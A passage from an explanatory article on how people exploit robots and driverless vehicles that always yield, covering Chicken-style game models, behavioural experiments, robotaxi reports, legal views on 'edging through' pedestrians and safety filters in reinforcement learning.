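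If the robot has a true guarantee, its safety constraint cannot be violated when it yields. The model is symmetric, so the constraint also cannot be violated when only the person yields. The expected risk is then W_GG(1 − x)(1 − y), where W_GG is the risk when both sides go. This is zero for a robot that always yields, even if everybody exploits it. With the controller, the risk reaches zero only once everybody yields. At the start of the Type A run, with 90% of people yielding, both sides would go in 3.6% of encounters.

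As in the daily crossing, exploitation then delays the robot but does not affect the safety that the guarantee covers. Zhang and colleagues' result applies to robots with only probabilistic assurance, since bolder people give an imperfect robot more opportunities to fail. It does not show that a deterministic guarantee fails.

Exploitation can also cause harm that the constraint does not cover. A pedestrian who gets used to stepping out in front of robots may do the same in front of a human driver. A driver who cuts in front of a yielding car may hit a cyclist in the next lane.

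### What the controller asks of people

In Type A, the controller's robot goes in about 26% of encounters, which is a lot of deliberate aggression for 0.23 fewer crashes per 1,000. The controller limits only the average risk. Total reward is higher, but some of it shifts from the person to the robot. Compared with an always-yielding robot that everybody exploits, the robot's reward rises from 18 to 74, while the person's falls from 97 to 53. Some of that loss is fair, since the person was taking advantage of the robot, but people who would have yielded anyway also face a robot that pushes ahead.

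The controller relies on people responding to the robot's behaviour. If half of them never yield whatever the robot does, the controller with k = 1 makes the robot go in 76% of encounters to try to get them to yield. This causes 1.20 crashes per 1,000 encounters, compared with 1.09 for an always-yielding robot that everybody exploits. In Type A, the controller is more dangerous than the always-yielding robot once more than about a third of people never yield.

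Always yielding causes more crashes than the controller does in the long run only if more than about 26% of people exploit it. If a share e of people go and the rest yield, a robot that always yields has 0.78 + 0.31e crashes per 1,000 encounters, compared with the controller's long-run figure of 0.86. The model assumes that e eventually reaches 100%, which experiments with people can help to check.

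### Experiments with cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which nearly 2,000 people played games for money with another person or an AI program. Each participant played once and knew which kind of partner they had. One of the games was Chicken, which has almost the same structure as the daily crossing. If both players yield, each gets 70 points. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing.

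In the Trust game, the first player can take a risk by trusting the second, who then chooses whether to share the proceeds or keep them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. In the Reciprocity game, one player has taken a risk for the other's benefit, and the other can repay this or exploit it. The table shows how many participants cooperated, which in Chicken means yielding.

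| Game | With a person | With an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |

The difference was statistically significant in every game except the Stag Hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner earns nothing extra. In Chicken, 67% of participants expected a person to yield and 70% expected the AI to, so distrust does not explain the results. In the Reciprocity game, participants felt less guilty about exploiting a cooperative AI than a cooperative person.

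The effect held up well when Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game with new descriptions of the AI, but it was weaker in Chicken, where more people yielded than before. The researchers attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they ran the new experiments.

Many participants did not exploit the AI, even though doing so would have earned them more points on average. The AI copied the choices of earlier human players, so in Chicken it yielded about 69% of the time. Against it, going earns about 69 points on average and yielding about 55, yet 56% of participants yielded. Even among those who expected the AI to yield, 57% yielded. The share who went, 44%, is above the 26% at which always yielding becomes the riskier policy in Type A, but the comparison is loose because the rewards were different and nobody in the game could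 get hurt. Participants also played only once, so they had no chance to learn.

### Longer games and other countries

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gave people more time to learn, with 698 participants playing at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played with a person and half with a bot. Within each half, some were told correctly whether their partner was a person or a bot and others were told the opposite. This separated the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants believed their partner to be.

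Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, including participants who were misinformed about their partner. But when people knew their partner was a bot, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage over human partners. What people were told about their partner made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, and they did not overcome the bias in 50 rounds. Another 190 participants learned before the game that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but they behaved much the same as participants who had not received this advice.

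This bot rewarded cooperation and forgave occasional lapses but, unlike a robot that always yields, it punished repeated ones. People cooperated less with it when they knew it was a bot, but their cooperation stayed roughly constant. The experiment is good evidence of a prejudice against machines, but it does not show what people do when a machine never retaliates.

An experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2020), which placed programmed bots in a network of human players, comes closer. According to Zhang and colleagues, who cite it, people exploited bots that always cooperated, and most eventually stopped cooperating with them. This supports the direction of the model's prediction, although not everyone stopped cooperating and the experiment involved sharing money rather than road space.

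Exploitation may also depend on where people live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from the earlier American experiments. As second players in the Trust game, 56% of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI, against 34% of Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated at almost the same rate with people (41%) and AI (42%). Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did so, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7.

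The study cannot rule out a small amount of AI exploitation in Japan, because it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in its data. The difference between the countries was clear in the Trust game but not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody benefited from the AI's winnings, so people may be more considerate towards a delivery robot if they know it is carrying someone's order.

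The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) finds that people often cooperate less with machines, but that the overall effect of AI on cooperation depends on the setting. Communication can change how much people cooperate. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) tested 48 people in a maze game with the same incentives as the prisoner's dilemma. Two learning programs failed to establish consistent cooperation with people, as did other people who were not allowed to talk. When one of the programs could send messages, it learned to cooperate with people nearly as well as people do with each other. *Cooperating with machines* (2018) reports that a program with signalling matched human levels of cooperation in a variety of repeated games. In Zhang and colleagues' model, players cannot send messages or agree to take turns.

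### Driving with automatic help

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people play a version of Chicken with small robot cars that they drove remotely. Each driver could go straight or swerve. A driver did best by going straight while the other swerved, so the pair could share the benefit by taking turns. The accompanying dataset, *Chicken game with safety assistance* (2023), covers 300 people in 150 pairs. They drove manually or with automatic braking, automatic steering or both, and some pairs could send messages.

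Automatic braking made people more willing to give way, and automatic steering made them less willing, according to a summary by the research laboratory Sony CSL. Drivers with automatic steering put their own interests first, and the pairs didn't develop any give and take. Messaging didn't help, because these drivers hardly used it. The effect continued after the researchers switched the assistance off.

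Shirado and colleagues suggest that the key factor is whether the technology supports a driver's decisions or replaces them. A follow-up with 240 people, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. Realistic surroundings encouraged people to communicate and cooperate, but automatic steering made them more self-interested, and this second effect was stronger.

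These experiments show that a safety system can change how people behave towards each other, and that the change can outlast the system. Both parties in each interaction were people, so the experiments do not measure how people treat a robot that always yields. But they make it more plausible that habits people learn around yielding robots could carry over to encounters with human drivers, where no guarantee protects them.

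### Robotaxis on the street

Driverless taxis don't always yield, so they are an imperfect test of how people treat a robot that does. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, December 2024) summarised a test by the journalist Geoffrey Fowler at a marked crossing in San Francisco. More than a dozen times, cars from the robotaxi company Waymo drove past as he tried to cross. A year later, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported that the cars used to let others go first at stop signs but had begun to drive more assertively and less patiently around pedestrians. The change fits the idea that yielding too much causes problems in traffic, but we can't tell from it how many people had been exploiting the cars.

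Crash records can't settle this question either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. If people are exploiting these cars, the cars still crash less often than human drivers overall. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have been safer if people had treated them like any other car.

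*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, predicts that exploitation will spread as robotaxis become common. Pedestrians would cross in the middle of the block, delivery drivers would double-park in front of robotaxis, and cyclists would merge without checking. The harm would mostly be delay, which passengers answering emails may hardly notice but parents rushing to a nursery would. To test this forecast, researchers would have to record how often people step out, cut in or block the road in front of robotaxis and human drivers on the same streets, and repeat the count as people gain experience with robotaxis.

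## Can a small chance of not yielding stop people from exploiting a robot?

A robot can in theory stop people from exploiting it by not yielding in a tiny share of encounters. But people may never notice a share that small, and if it were large enough to notice, a big fleet would regularly injure people.

### How large the threat must be

In the daily crossing, let p be the probability that the robot goes. A pedestrian who goes loses pC seconds on average, since she loses nothing when the robot yields. If she yields, she loses p + (1 − p)b. The two are equal when

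p = b / (C − 1 + b).

The pedestrian does better to yield if the robot goes more often than this, and to go if it goes less often. C in this formula is the pedestrian's crash cost. By the same argument, the robot's crash cost determines how often the pedestrian goes. These two probabilities are the table's mixed Nash equilibrium.

With b at half a second and C at 100 seconds for both the robot and the pedestrian, each goes in about 0.5% of encounters, and they crash in about 1 in 40,000. In 99% of encounters both yield. The robot loses about half a second on average, compared with a full second when everybody exploits it, but the pedestrian, who lost nothing while exploiting the robot, also loses half a second. The threat therefore saves no time overall and adds a small chance of a crash.

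| Crash cost C for both | Chance that each goes | Crashes per encounter | Robot's average loss | Crashes with a million encounters a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 20% | 1 in 25 | 0.6 s | 40,000 a day |
| 100 s | 0.5% | 1 in 40,000 | 0.5 s | 25 a day |
| 1,000,000 s | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 trillion | 0.5 s | One in 11,000 years |

At C = 100, a fleet with a million encounters a day would save its owners about 140 hours of robot time daily, or five and a half hours per crash.

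The last row looks far more attractive and is probably closer to how people value their safety. A million seconds is less than 12 days, and most people would give up more than that to avoid a serious injury. But a pedestrian who met the robot every day would wait about 5,500 years, on average, to see it go ahead, so she could learn of the threat only if somebody told her.

A deliberate threat of this size may also be unnecessary. The pedestrian's calculation is the same whether the robot goes on purpose or because its camera missed her. If the robot overlooks people once in two million encounters, a pedestrian with a C of a million seconds already has enough reason to yield. If she exploits the robot anyway, she is ignoring risks of that size, and another is unlikely to change her mind. The designer would need a chance large enough for people to notice. At 0.5%, a daily pedestrian would see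 the robot go about twice a year, but that rate causes 25 crashes a day when pedestrians go equally often.

### The freezing robot problem

Half a second per encounter hardly seems worth a crash, but the case for threatening not to yield is stronger if exploitation can stop a robot altogether. Soni and Fox describe the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot makes little or no progress because its safety program is too cautious. On a busy street, pedestrians may step out one after another, so the robot never gets a turn. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) credits the name to Trautman and Krause (2010).

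Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* describes what the result could be for a whole city. In its scenario, Manhattan is gridlocked, pedestrians cross wherever they like, and children play basketball on residential streets.

The evidence so far suggests a much milder problem. A 2018 consultation paper by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales cited a trial in which pedestrians knowingly obstructed driverless minibuses once every three hours, which is a nuisance but would not bring a bus service to a halt. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human drivers, possibly because they were unsure what the vehicles would do. This caution could fade as people get used to automated vehicles.

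Exploitation does not necessarily make the streets more dangerous. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can wait, walk the bicycle across or ride. In equilibrium, the automated vehicle always stops, so the cyclist always rides. In front of a human driver, who may not stop, the cyclist mostly waits and only sometimes rides. Over a million simulated rounds, collisions became rarer as the share of automated vehicles rose, even though cyclists rode out in front of them. This result follows largely from the assumption that automated vehicles never fail to stop.

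A robot can also freeze without anyone exploiting it. In a dense crowd, somebody is always in the way, and a threat of not yielding would do little good because people may have no room to step aside.

### Sequential Chicken

The daily crossing treats an encounter as one decision, but real pedestrians and vehicles watch each other as they approach. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, introduced *Sequential Chicken*, a model that breaks the approach into a series of small games.

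The pedestrian and the vehicle move along two lines of squares that meet at a collision point. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If both are within the last two squares together, they crash. Otherwise each wants to arrive as early as possible. If the vehicle is y squares from the collision point and the pedestrian is x squares away, their choices lead to one of four new positions:

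| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | y − 1, x − 1 | y − 1, x − 2 |
| **Vehicle fast** | y − 2, x − 1 | y − 2, x − 2 |

Once each cell in this table is replaced by the value of the position it leads to, the table's equilibrium value is the value of the present position. A computer calculates these values by working backwards from the final positions, where the players have either crashed or passed. The calculation always ends because both players keep moving forward.

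A simplified version shows how the threat builds up. Suppose the two are level, with k turns left before they collide. If only one slows, that player loses a second and the conflict is over. If both slow, each loses b and they are still level. If neither slows, they are also still level. Let V be each player's expected loss when they are still level after this turn. In equilibrium, each player slows with probability

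r = (V − 1) / (2V − 1 + b),

and the expected loss before the turn is (1 − r)V. After the last turn V is C, the cost of a crash. With C = 100 and b = 0.5, each player slows with a probability of 5% when ten turns remain, 40% when six remain and just under 50% on the last turn. The full model has the same pattern. The probability of yielding on each turn rises towards one half, and the probability of having yielded by then approaches one without reaching it.

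In the simplified version, the two crash in about 1 encounter out of 230, and each loses 1.03 seconds on average. That is slightly more than the one second an exploited robot loses, so the robot gains nothing from the threat. The daily crossing gave a better result because the encounter ended when both yielded, whereas here they still have to settle who goes first after both slow. For the threat to help, an exploited robot has to lose more time than a single delay, as it does when one pedestrian follows another.

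The risk of a crash also depends on what the model leaves out. Fox and colleagues found that optimal play must include some chance of a collision when position is the only signal, and suggested other kinds of signalling to reduce it. Soni and Fox's version has no action for stopping completely, which keeps the calculation finite. A real delivery robot can stop, so it would have to accept a chance of crashing only if its designer forbade it from stopping in time.

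Researchers disagree about what happens when the pedestrian has more to lose than the vehicle. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side yields more often. Soni and Fox write that the stronger side yields less often and the weaker side's behaviour stays the same. The mixed equilibrium of the daily crossing gives neither result, because each side goes with the probability that makes the other side indifferent between going and yielding. If C is a million seconds for the pedestrian and 100 for the robot, the robot goes once in two million encounters and the pedestrian once in 200. The pedestrian has far more to lose but goes 10,000 times as often. Few people would behave like this, which is a reason to doubt that mixed equilibria predict real encounters between unequal parties.

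### A trial with a real vehicle

In April 2026, Soni and Fox published the first test of Sequential Chicken with people and a real driverless vehicle. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger and had a firmware speed limit of 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to place one foot in every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual walking speed. They read that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first, as a human driver would.

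Every half second, the controller predicted whether the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the crossing point at about the same time. If so, it chose "fast" or "slow" (half speed) at random, using the model's equilibrium probabilities. Software removed the pedestrian from the images the vehicle used for planning, so it did not steer around people. This also disabled its normal obstacle avoidance. A safety operator in the vehicle held down a handle throughout that cut power to the motors when released.

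Soni and Fox recorded 20 crossings by each of 27 people. Of 5,773 data points, 572 were conflict states, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle would have collided at their current speeds. Pedestrians slowed immediately in 26% of these states and eventually went first in 57%. The 57% figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept the contests close by starting the vehicle nearer after it lost and further away after it won.

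The pedestrians' timing fitted the model well. Almost none had yielded by the time they were four metres from the crossing point, and almost all who had not gone first yielded before reaching it. Within the last metre they yielded more readily than the model predicts, but few got that far without yielding.

The model fitted best with a crash cost of 3 seconds, although the vehicle was programmed with 100. In the daily crossing, a mismatch of this size would make the threat useless. A robot programmed with C = 100 goes in 0.5% of encounters. A pedestrian whose C is 3 loses on average 0.015 seconds by going and about half a second by yielding, so she always goes.

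The operator made three emergency stops. All the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without an operator.

### What people fear when the vehicle cannot hit them

In these three incidents, participants had found a part of the system that always yields and took advantage of it, which is a small example of the exploitation that the vehicle's threat was meant to prevent. The instructions told everyone that an operator would abort the crossing if their safety was at risk, and that they would then count as "dead" and fail that crossing. Anyone who trusted the operator faced a failed attempt and an uncomfortable moment, but not an injury. The fitted 3 seconds may be a fair measure of how bad that outcome is, but it cannot measure how bad it is to be run over.

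In earlier experiments, the result depended strongly on the setting. Camara and Fox describe a study in which pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory. Participants again treated a crash as about as bad as losing 3 seconds, and seemed to see the task as a competition. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people treated a crash as almost infinitely worse than losing time. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), a description of the vehicle, likewise reports that people did not consistently behave realistically in the laboratory and that they behaved more realistically in virtual reality. A robot programmed with the laboratory value would go in a fifth of encounters, whereas one programmed with the virtual-reality value would almost never go.

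Soni and Fox's trial is good evidence that people negotiate with a slow vehicle roughly as the model predicts. It did not test whether a threat reduces exploitation, because no participants faced a vehicle that always yields. Researchers could safely make that comparison for threats milder than a collision, but no ethical trial can include a real chance of being hit. The central claim about deliberate collisions therefore has to rest on theory, simulation and virtual reality.

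### Discomfort instead of collision

Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes undesirable and unethical. They propose replacing the rare, severe penalty with a frequent, mild one, in which the robot comes uncomfortably close to people who refuse to yield. Camara and Fox (2020) had earlier observed that human drivers already do this when they deliberately come close to a pedestrian to scare them and signal that they should yield.

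The idea draws on *proxemics*, the study of how much space people need around them. The anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished an intimate zone, which reaches 0.45 metres from the body, a personal zone out to 1.2 metres, a social zone out to 3.6 metres and a public zone beyond. Camara and Fox relate these zones to physical danger. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide approaching at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², would need about 4.1 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s would need 1.3 seconds to cross its path, and the car would cover 6.4 metres in that time. If the car is between 4.1 and 6.4 metres away, the pedestrian cannot get across in time but the car can still stop, so she has to trust it to do so. Camara and Fox match this range to Hall's social zone, and the nearer range, where the car can no longer stop in time, to his personal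 zone.

In the daily crossing, this means replacing the pedestrian's loss from a crash with her loss from a close approach. That loss has to exceed the one second she loses by yielding to a robot that goes, or she will go whatever the robot does. If both sides count a close approach as a loss of 3 seconds, the first row of the earlier table applies, and each goes in 20% of encounters. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then cause 40,000 uncomfortable close approaches instead of 25 crashes.

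That is better, but it can still cause harm. A startled person may stumble or step back into the road. A blind person may not notice the robot approaching, so they face the risk without receiving the message. The robot also gives up some of its safety margin. To keep its guarantee inside a pedestrian's personal zone, the delivery robot in the stopping example has to slow to about 0.7 m/s at the outer edge and 0.1 m/s at the inner one. Even at these speeds, the robot may be annoying enough to stop people from exploiting it.

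The threat may also become less effective over time. People who dislike a close robot because it might hit them may stop minding once they learn that it never does, though the effect could last if they dislike the closeness itself. Soni and Fox's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their model treats a near miss and a collision as the same event.

Camara and Fox also mention horns, jets of water and screens that draw attention to people who block the way. They are unsure whether such penalties would be legal. The closest precedent they cite is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that made some users sad by showing them negative news stories without their consent. Critics widely considered the experiment unethical, although nobody was physically hurt.

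### Choosing a risk on purpose

The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart asked the public whether a vehicle may "edge through" pedestrians, which might injure someone who does not move. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis, 125 respondents addressed the question. About 60 were strongly against it and about 30 were in favour, mostly with conditions. The respondents were organisations and individuals who chose to reply, so the numbers do not measure public opinion, but the replies include most of the main arguments.

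Charles Fox, one of the developers of Sequential Chicken, gave the strongest defence, arguing that no vehicle can make progress without a credible threat. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, in which the threat would very rarely be carried out. Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, expected edging through to be necessary in most city centres. The law firm Mills & Reeve and the developer FiveAI said that pedestrians who step in front of a vehicle today already expect some risk. The commissions noted that a human driver with right of way may edge forward on a busy shopping street, at some risk of touching somebody.

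The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it looks. A driver who edges forward puts pressure on the people in front, but she usually watches them and stops if they stay put. Sequential Chicken requires a vehicle that sometimes keeps going when the other side does too. One respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately making contact, which it thought "unlikely to ever be acceptable". Human drivers do hit people, sometimes while driving aggressively, but the law treats that as a wrong and not as a way of managing traffic.

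Several objections concerned the people who would be hit. Deafblind UK would accept edging only if the vehicle stopped before any contact, because some people cannot hear it, see it or move away quickly. The main problem with deterrence is that it hurts people who are unaware of the threat. Suppose a robot does not yield in 1% of encounters, and every pedestrian who notices it yields. Nobody trying to exploit the robot is hurt. But if one pedestrian in a thousand does not notice it and walks on, a fleet with a million daily encounters would hit ten people a day.

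A vehicle may also misread the situation. The commissions gave the example of people gathered around a casualty in the road. A human driver would understand at once why they were not moving. A vehicle would also have to recognise processions and lines of schoolchildren, which international traffic rules forbid drivers to cut through.

Camara and Fox warn that a collision caused by a deliberate programming decision might count as premeditated, and a resulting death as murder. This may overstate the danger to programmers. Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury, and a designer who chooses a tiny risk hopes that nobody will be hurt. A lesser charge seems more plausible. Whatever the charge, the program would make the designer's defence harder because it would contain the chosen probability. EU machinery law already requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards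 where they can.

Someone who judges policies only by their results could still defend the threat. If robots that freeze drove people back to ordinary cars, and those cars killed more people than the threat did, the threat would save lives. The argument is valid, but it depends on robots really freezing and milder measures failing, and neither has been established yet.

A fine is one milder measure. In the daily crossing, a fine worth more than half a second of a pedestrian's time would stop her from exploiting a robot that always yields, if she always had to pay it. If the authorities caught one offender in a hundred, the fine would have to be worth more than 50 seconds. Michieli and Badia add a fine to their zebra crossing and find that the only equilibrium is for the cyclist to wait and the vehicle to go. However, they also raise the cyclist's reward for waiting. With their original value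 of 3 for waiting while the vehicle stops, the cyclist would still ride across, because riding would be worth 5 even after the fine.

Fines also have opponents. The United Kingdom has never had a law against jaywalking, and the commissions doubted that the shortcomings of automated vehicles justified restricting pedestrians. A group of officials who manage rights of way pointed out that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. Still, a fine costs an offender only money, and a court can cancel it if the robot was wrong.

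### Equilibria that allow for careless people

The threat depends on pedestrians behaving almost exactly as the equilibrium predicts. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, show how fragile this can make it. In their example, a father and daughter want to cross the road as a driverless vehicle approaches. They can wait or cross, and the vehicle can keep its speed, slow down or stop.

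The game has three Nash equilibria. In one the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, in another it stops and they cross, and in the third both sides randomise. The vehicle does best in the first, but if the family crosses anyway, the vehicle's payoff falls to −50 and the family's to −100. Worst-case planning is too cautious, because the vehicle stops and the family also waits.

Lanzetti and colleagues propose a compromise, the *strategically robust equilibrium*. Each player chooses the strategy with the best expected payoff against the worst behaviour within a certain distance of what the other is expected to do. In this example, the distance ε is the amount of probability that can shift from one action to another. If the family is expected to wait, the vehicle prepares for a probability of up to ε that they will cross. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibria, and ε =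 1 gives worst-case planning. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under the same conditions as a Nash equilibrium and that computing it belongs to the same complexity class.

| Robustness ε | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | The three original types |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; a mixed one |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and wait |

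For most values of ε, the vehicle slows down, as Lanzetti and colleagues think most human drivers would, and the family lets it pass. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family were certain to wait, the vehicle could do better by keeping its speed. But if as few as 3% of families cross anyway, slowing down gives the vehicle a higher and less variable payoff on average than keeping its speed.

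The vehicle can achieve this without randomising, but it doesn't guarantee safety. A decelerating vehicle can still hit the family, though less hard, and the method assigns such a collision a finite penalty. The family waits partly because of that danger, so the vehicle's predictable driving still acts as a threat.

In the daily crossing with C = 100, the same idea favours yielding. A side that expects the other to yield loses up to 100ε seconds by going and about half a second by yielding. Once ε exceeds about 0.5%, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for both to yield. Each then loses half a second, about as much as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and they never crash as long as both keep to it. The pedestrian has reason to yield only while she allows for at least a 0.5% chance that the robot will go, so she goes once she is sure that it never will.

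## Can a robot stay within a hard safety limit and still act unpredictably?

A robot can be unpredictable within a hard safety limit if it first works out which actions are safe whatever the person does, and then chooses randomly among only those. How unpredictable the robot can be depends on how many safe actions it has, and people can reduce that number, sometimes to one.

### Drawing only from safe actions

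In the earlier grid example, the robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and it needs a gap of at least 1 cell at speed 1, 3 cells at speed 2 and 6 cells at speed 3. At speed 2 with a gap of 6, the robot can safely hold its speed or slow to 1. If it holds its speed, it must slow down on the next step. If it slows down now, it can then either stop or stay at speed 1. The robot therefore has three safe plans for the next two steps, and nothing the person does can make any of them unsafe.

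If the robot tosses a fair coin whenever it has two options, it follows the first plan half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. It is hardest to predict when all three plans are equally likely, which requires it to hold its speed with probability one third. Always following the same plan would be just as safe, since randomising does not strengthen a hard guarantee.

*Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) defines the *width* of a game as the number of safe plans that remain against the most restrictive opponent. A computer can find the width by working backwards, adding up the widths of the available options on the robot's turn and taking the smallest on the opponent's turn. Here the width is 1 + 2 = 3. Over a fixed number of steps, a robot can keep its hard constraint and give no single course of play a probability above ρ if and only if the width is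 at least 1/ρ. Fremont and Seshia also prove that, for the kinds of game they study, finding the least predictable safe strategy is in the same complexity class as finding any safe strategy at all.

In one example, a patrolling drone on a 7 × 7 grid has to visit four places within 30 moves without colliding with a second drone, which may be hostile. The designer can add a soft constraint, in this case that the drone makes no repeat visits to the four places in at least three-quarters of runs. Under the resulting strategy, the drone never collides, and no sequence of moves by the two drones has a probability above about one in 450 billion. The patrolling drone has so many options partly because the second drone is not allowed to enter the four places or the cell between them.

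Other researchers measure unpredictability by entropy. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) looks for the policy that is hardest for an observer to predict while still meeting a formal specification, and *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) does the same for robots that work indefinitely. Both treat the robot's surroundings as random, not as an opponent trying to limit its options.

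An opponent can severely limit the robot's safe actions. In the grid example, a robot that has stopped may move off only if the gap is at least three cells. If a person stands two cells away, the robot's only safe action is to stay where it is. The width is then 1, and the robot is completely predictable while the person stands there.

### Learning inside a safety filter

Most robots are too complicated for a designer to count their safe plans. The designer can instead let the robot learn by trial and error while a safety filter checks every action it proposes. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that the filter need not limit how well the robot can learn to do its task, although many researchers have suspected that it does.

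Their robot tries to earn as much reward as possible on average, with later rewards counting for less, but its probability of ever violating the safety constraint must be zero. An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in the largest possible safe set. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. If such a filter exists and the robot starts in the safe set, the theorem has three parts:

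1. The robot stays in the safe set throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided that its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold.
3. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem.

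The third part follows from comparing two equations. Let r be the reward for an action, γ the discount on later rewards (between 0 and 1), and s′ the next state. For a robot that considers only safe actions, the best achievable reward from state s is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

A robot with a filter φ may propose anything, but the filter decides what it does:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

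The filter leaves every safe action unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one, so both equations take the maximum over the same set of actions. Each equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the two values of V are equal.

The theorem requires the robot to be safe whatever a person might do, however unlikely, but the robot relies on the probabilities of the person's actions when seeking reward. Those probabilities must stay the same over time, so the result does not cover a pedestrian who learns from the robot. The theorem also compares the robot's policy only with other safe policies, and it applies to the end of training, not to how long training takes.

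Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In one task the car had to drive past four pillars to a goal, and in the other it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square of walls. They compared two filters. The rollout filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned safe manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could come almost to a standstill. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe the situation was.

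With the rollout filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task. With the value filter, it committed some, but fewer than with two common methods that use no filter. Cars trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the others, and in the circle task the car learned fastest and earned the most reward with the rollout filter. These results are encouraging, but the setting is easy because the walls and pillars do not move and a stationary car is always safe. The rollout filter meets the theorem's condition for safety but not the one for optimal reward, because it may reject some safe actions.

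### A theorem for two players

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to opponents who adapt. In a *safety-critical Markov game*, two players act at the same time, each gains what the other loses, and a player who violates its own safety constraint loses immediately. The constraint includes requirements that concern the player alone, such as not falling over, and requirements that concern both players, such as not colliding.

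A collision can violate both players' constraints at once. If both players lost, the game would no longer be zero-sum, so the rules must assign fault to exactly one of them. In the experiments, the robot that was approaching the other faster is at fault.

Because the game is zero-sum, it has a *value*, the average payoff each side can guarantee against any opponent. A policy's *exploitability* is how far its payoff falls below this value against the opponent's best response. At a Nash equilibrium, both players' policies have zero exploitability.

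Suppose each player has a perfect filter, which allows only actions that are safe whatever the opponent does, and the two players reach an equilibrium in this filtered game. Wu and colleagues prove that the actions the filters let through form an equilibrium of the original game among players who use only safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could gain just as much by making the same switch in the filtered game, because its filter would leave that policy unchanged. This would contradict the assumption that the filtered game is at an equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching. The policies may be random, so the theorem covers a robot that chooses randomly among its safe actions.

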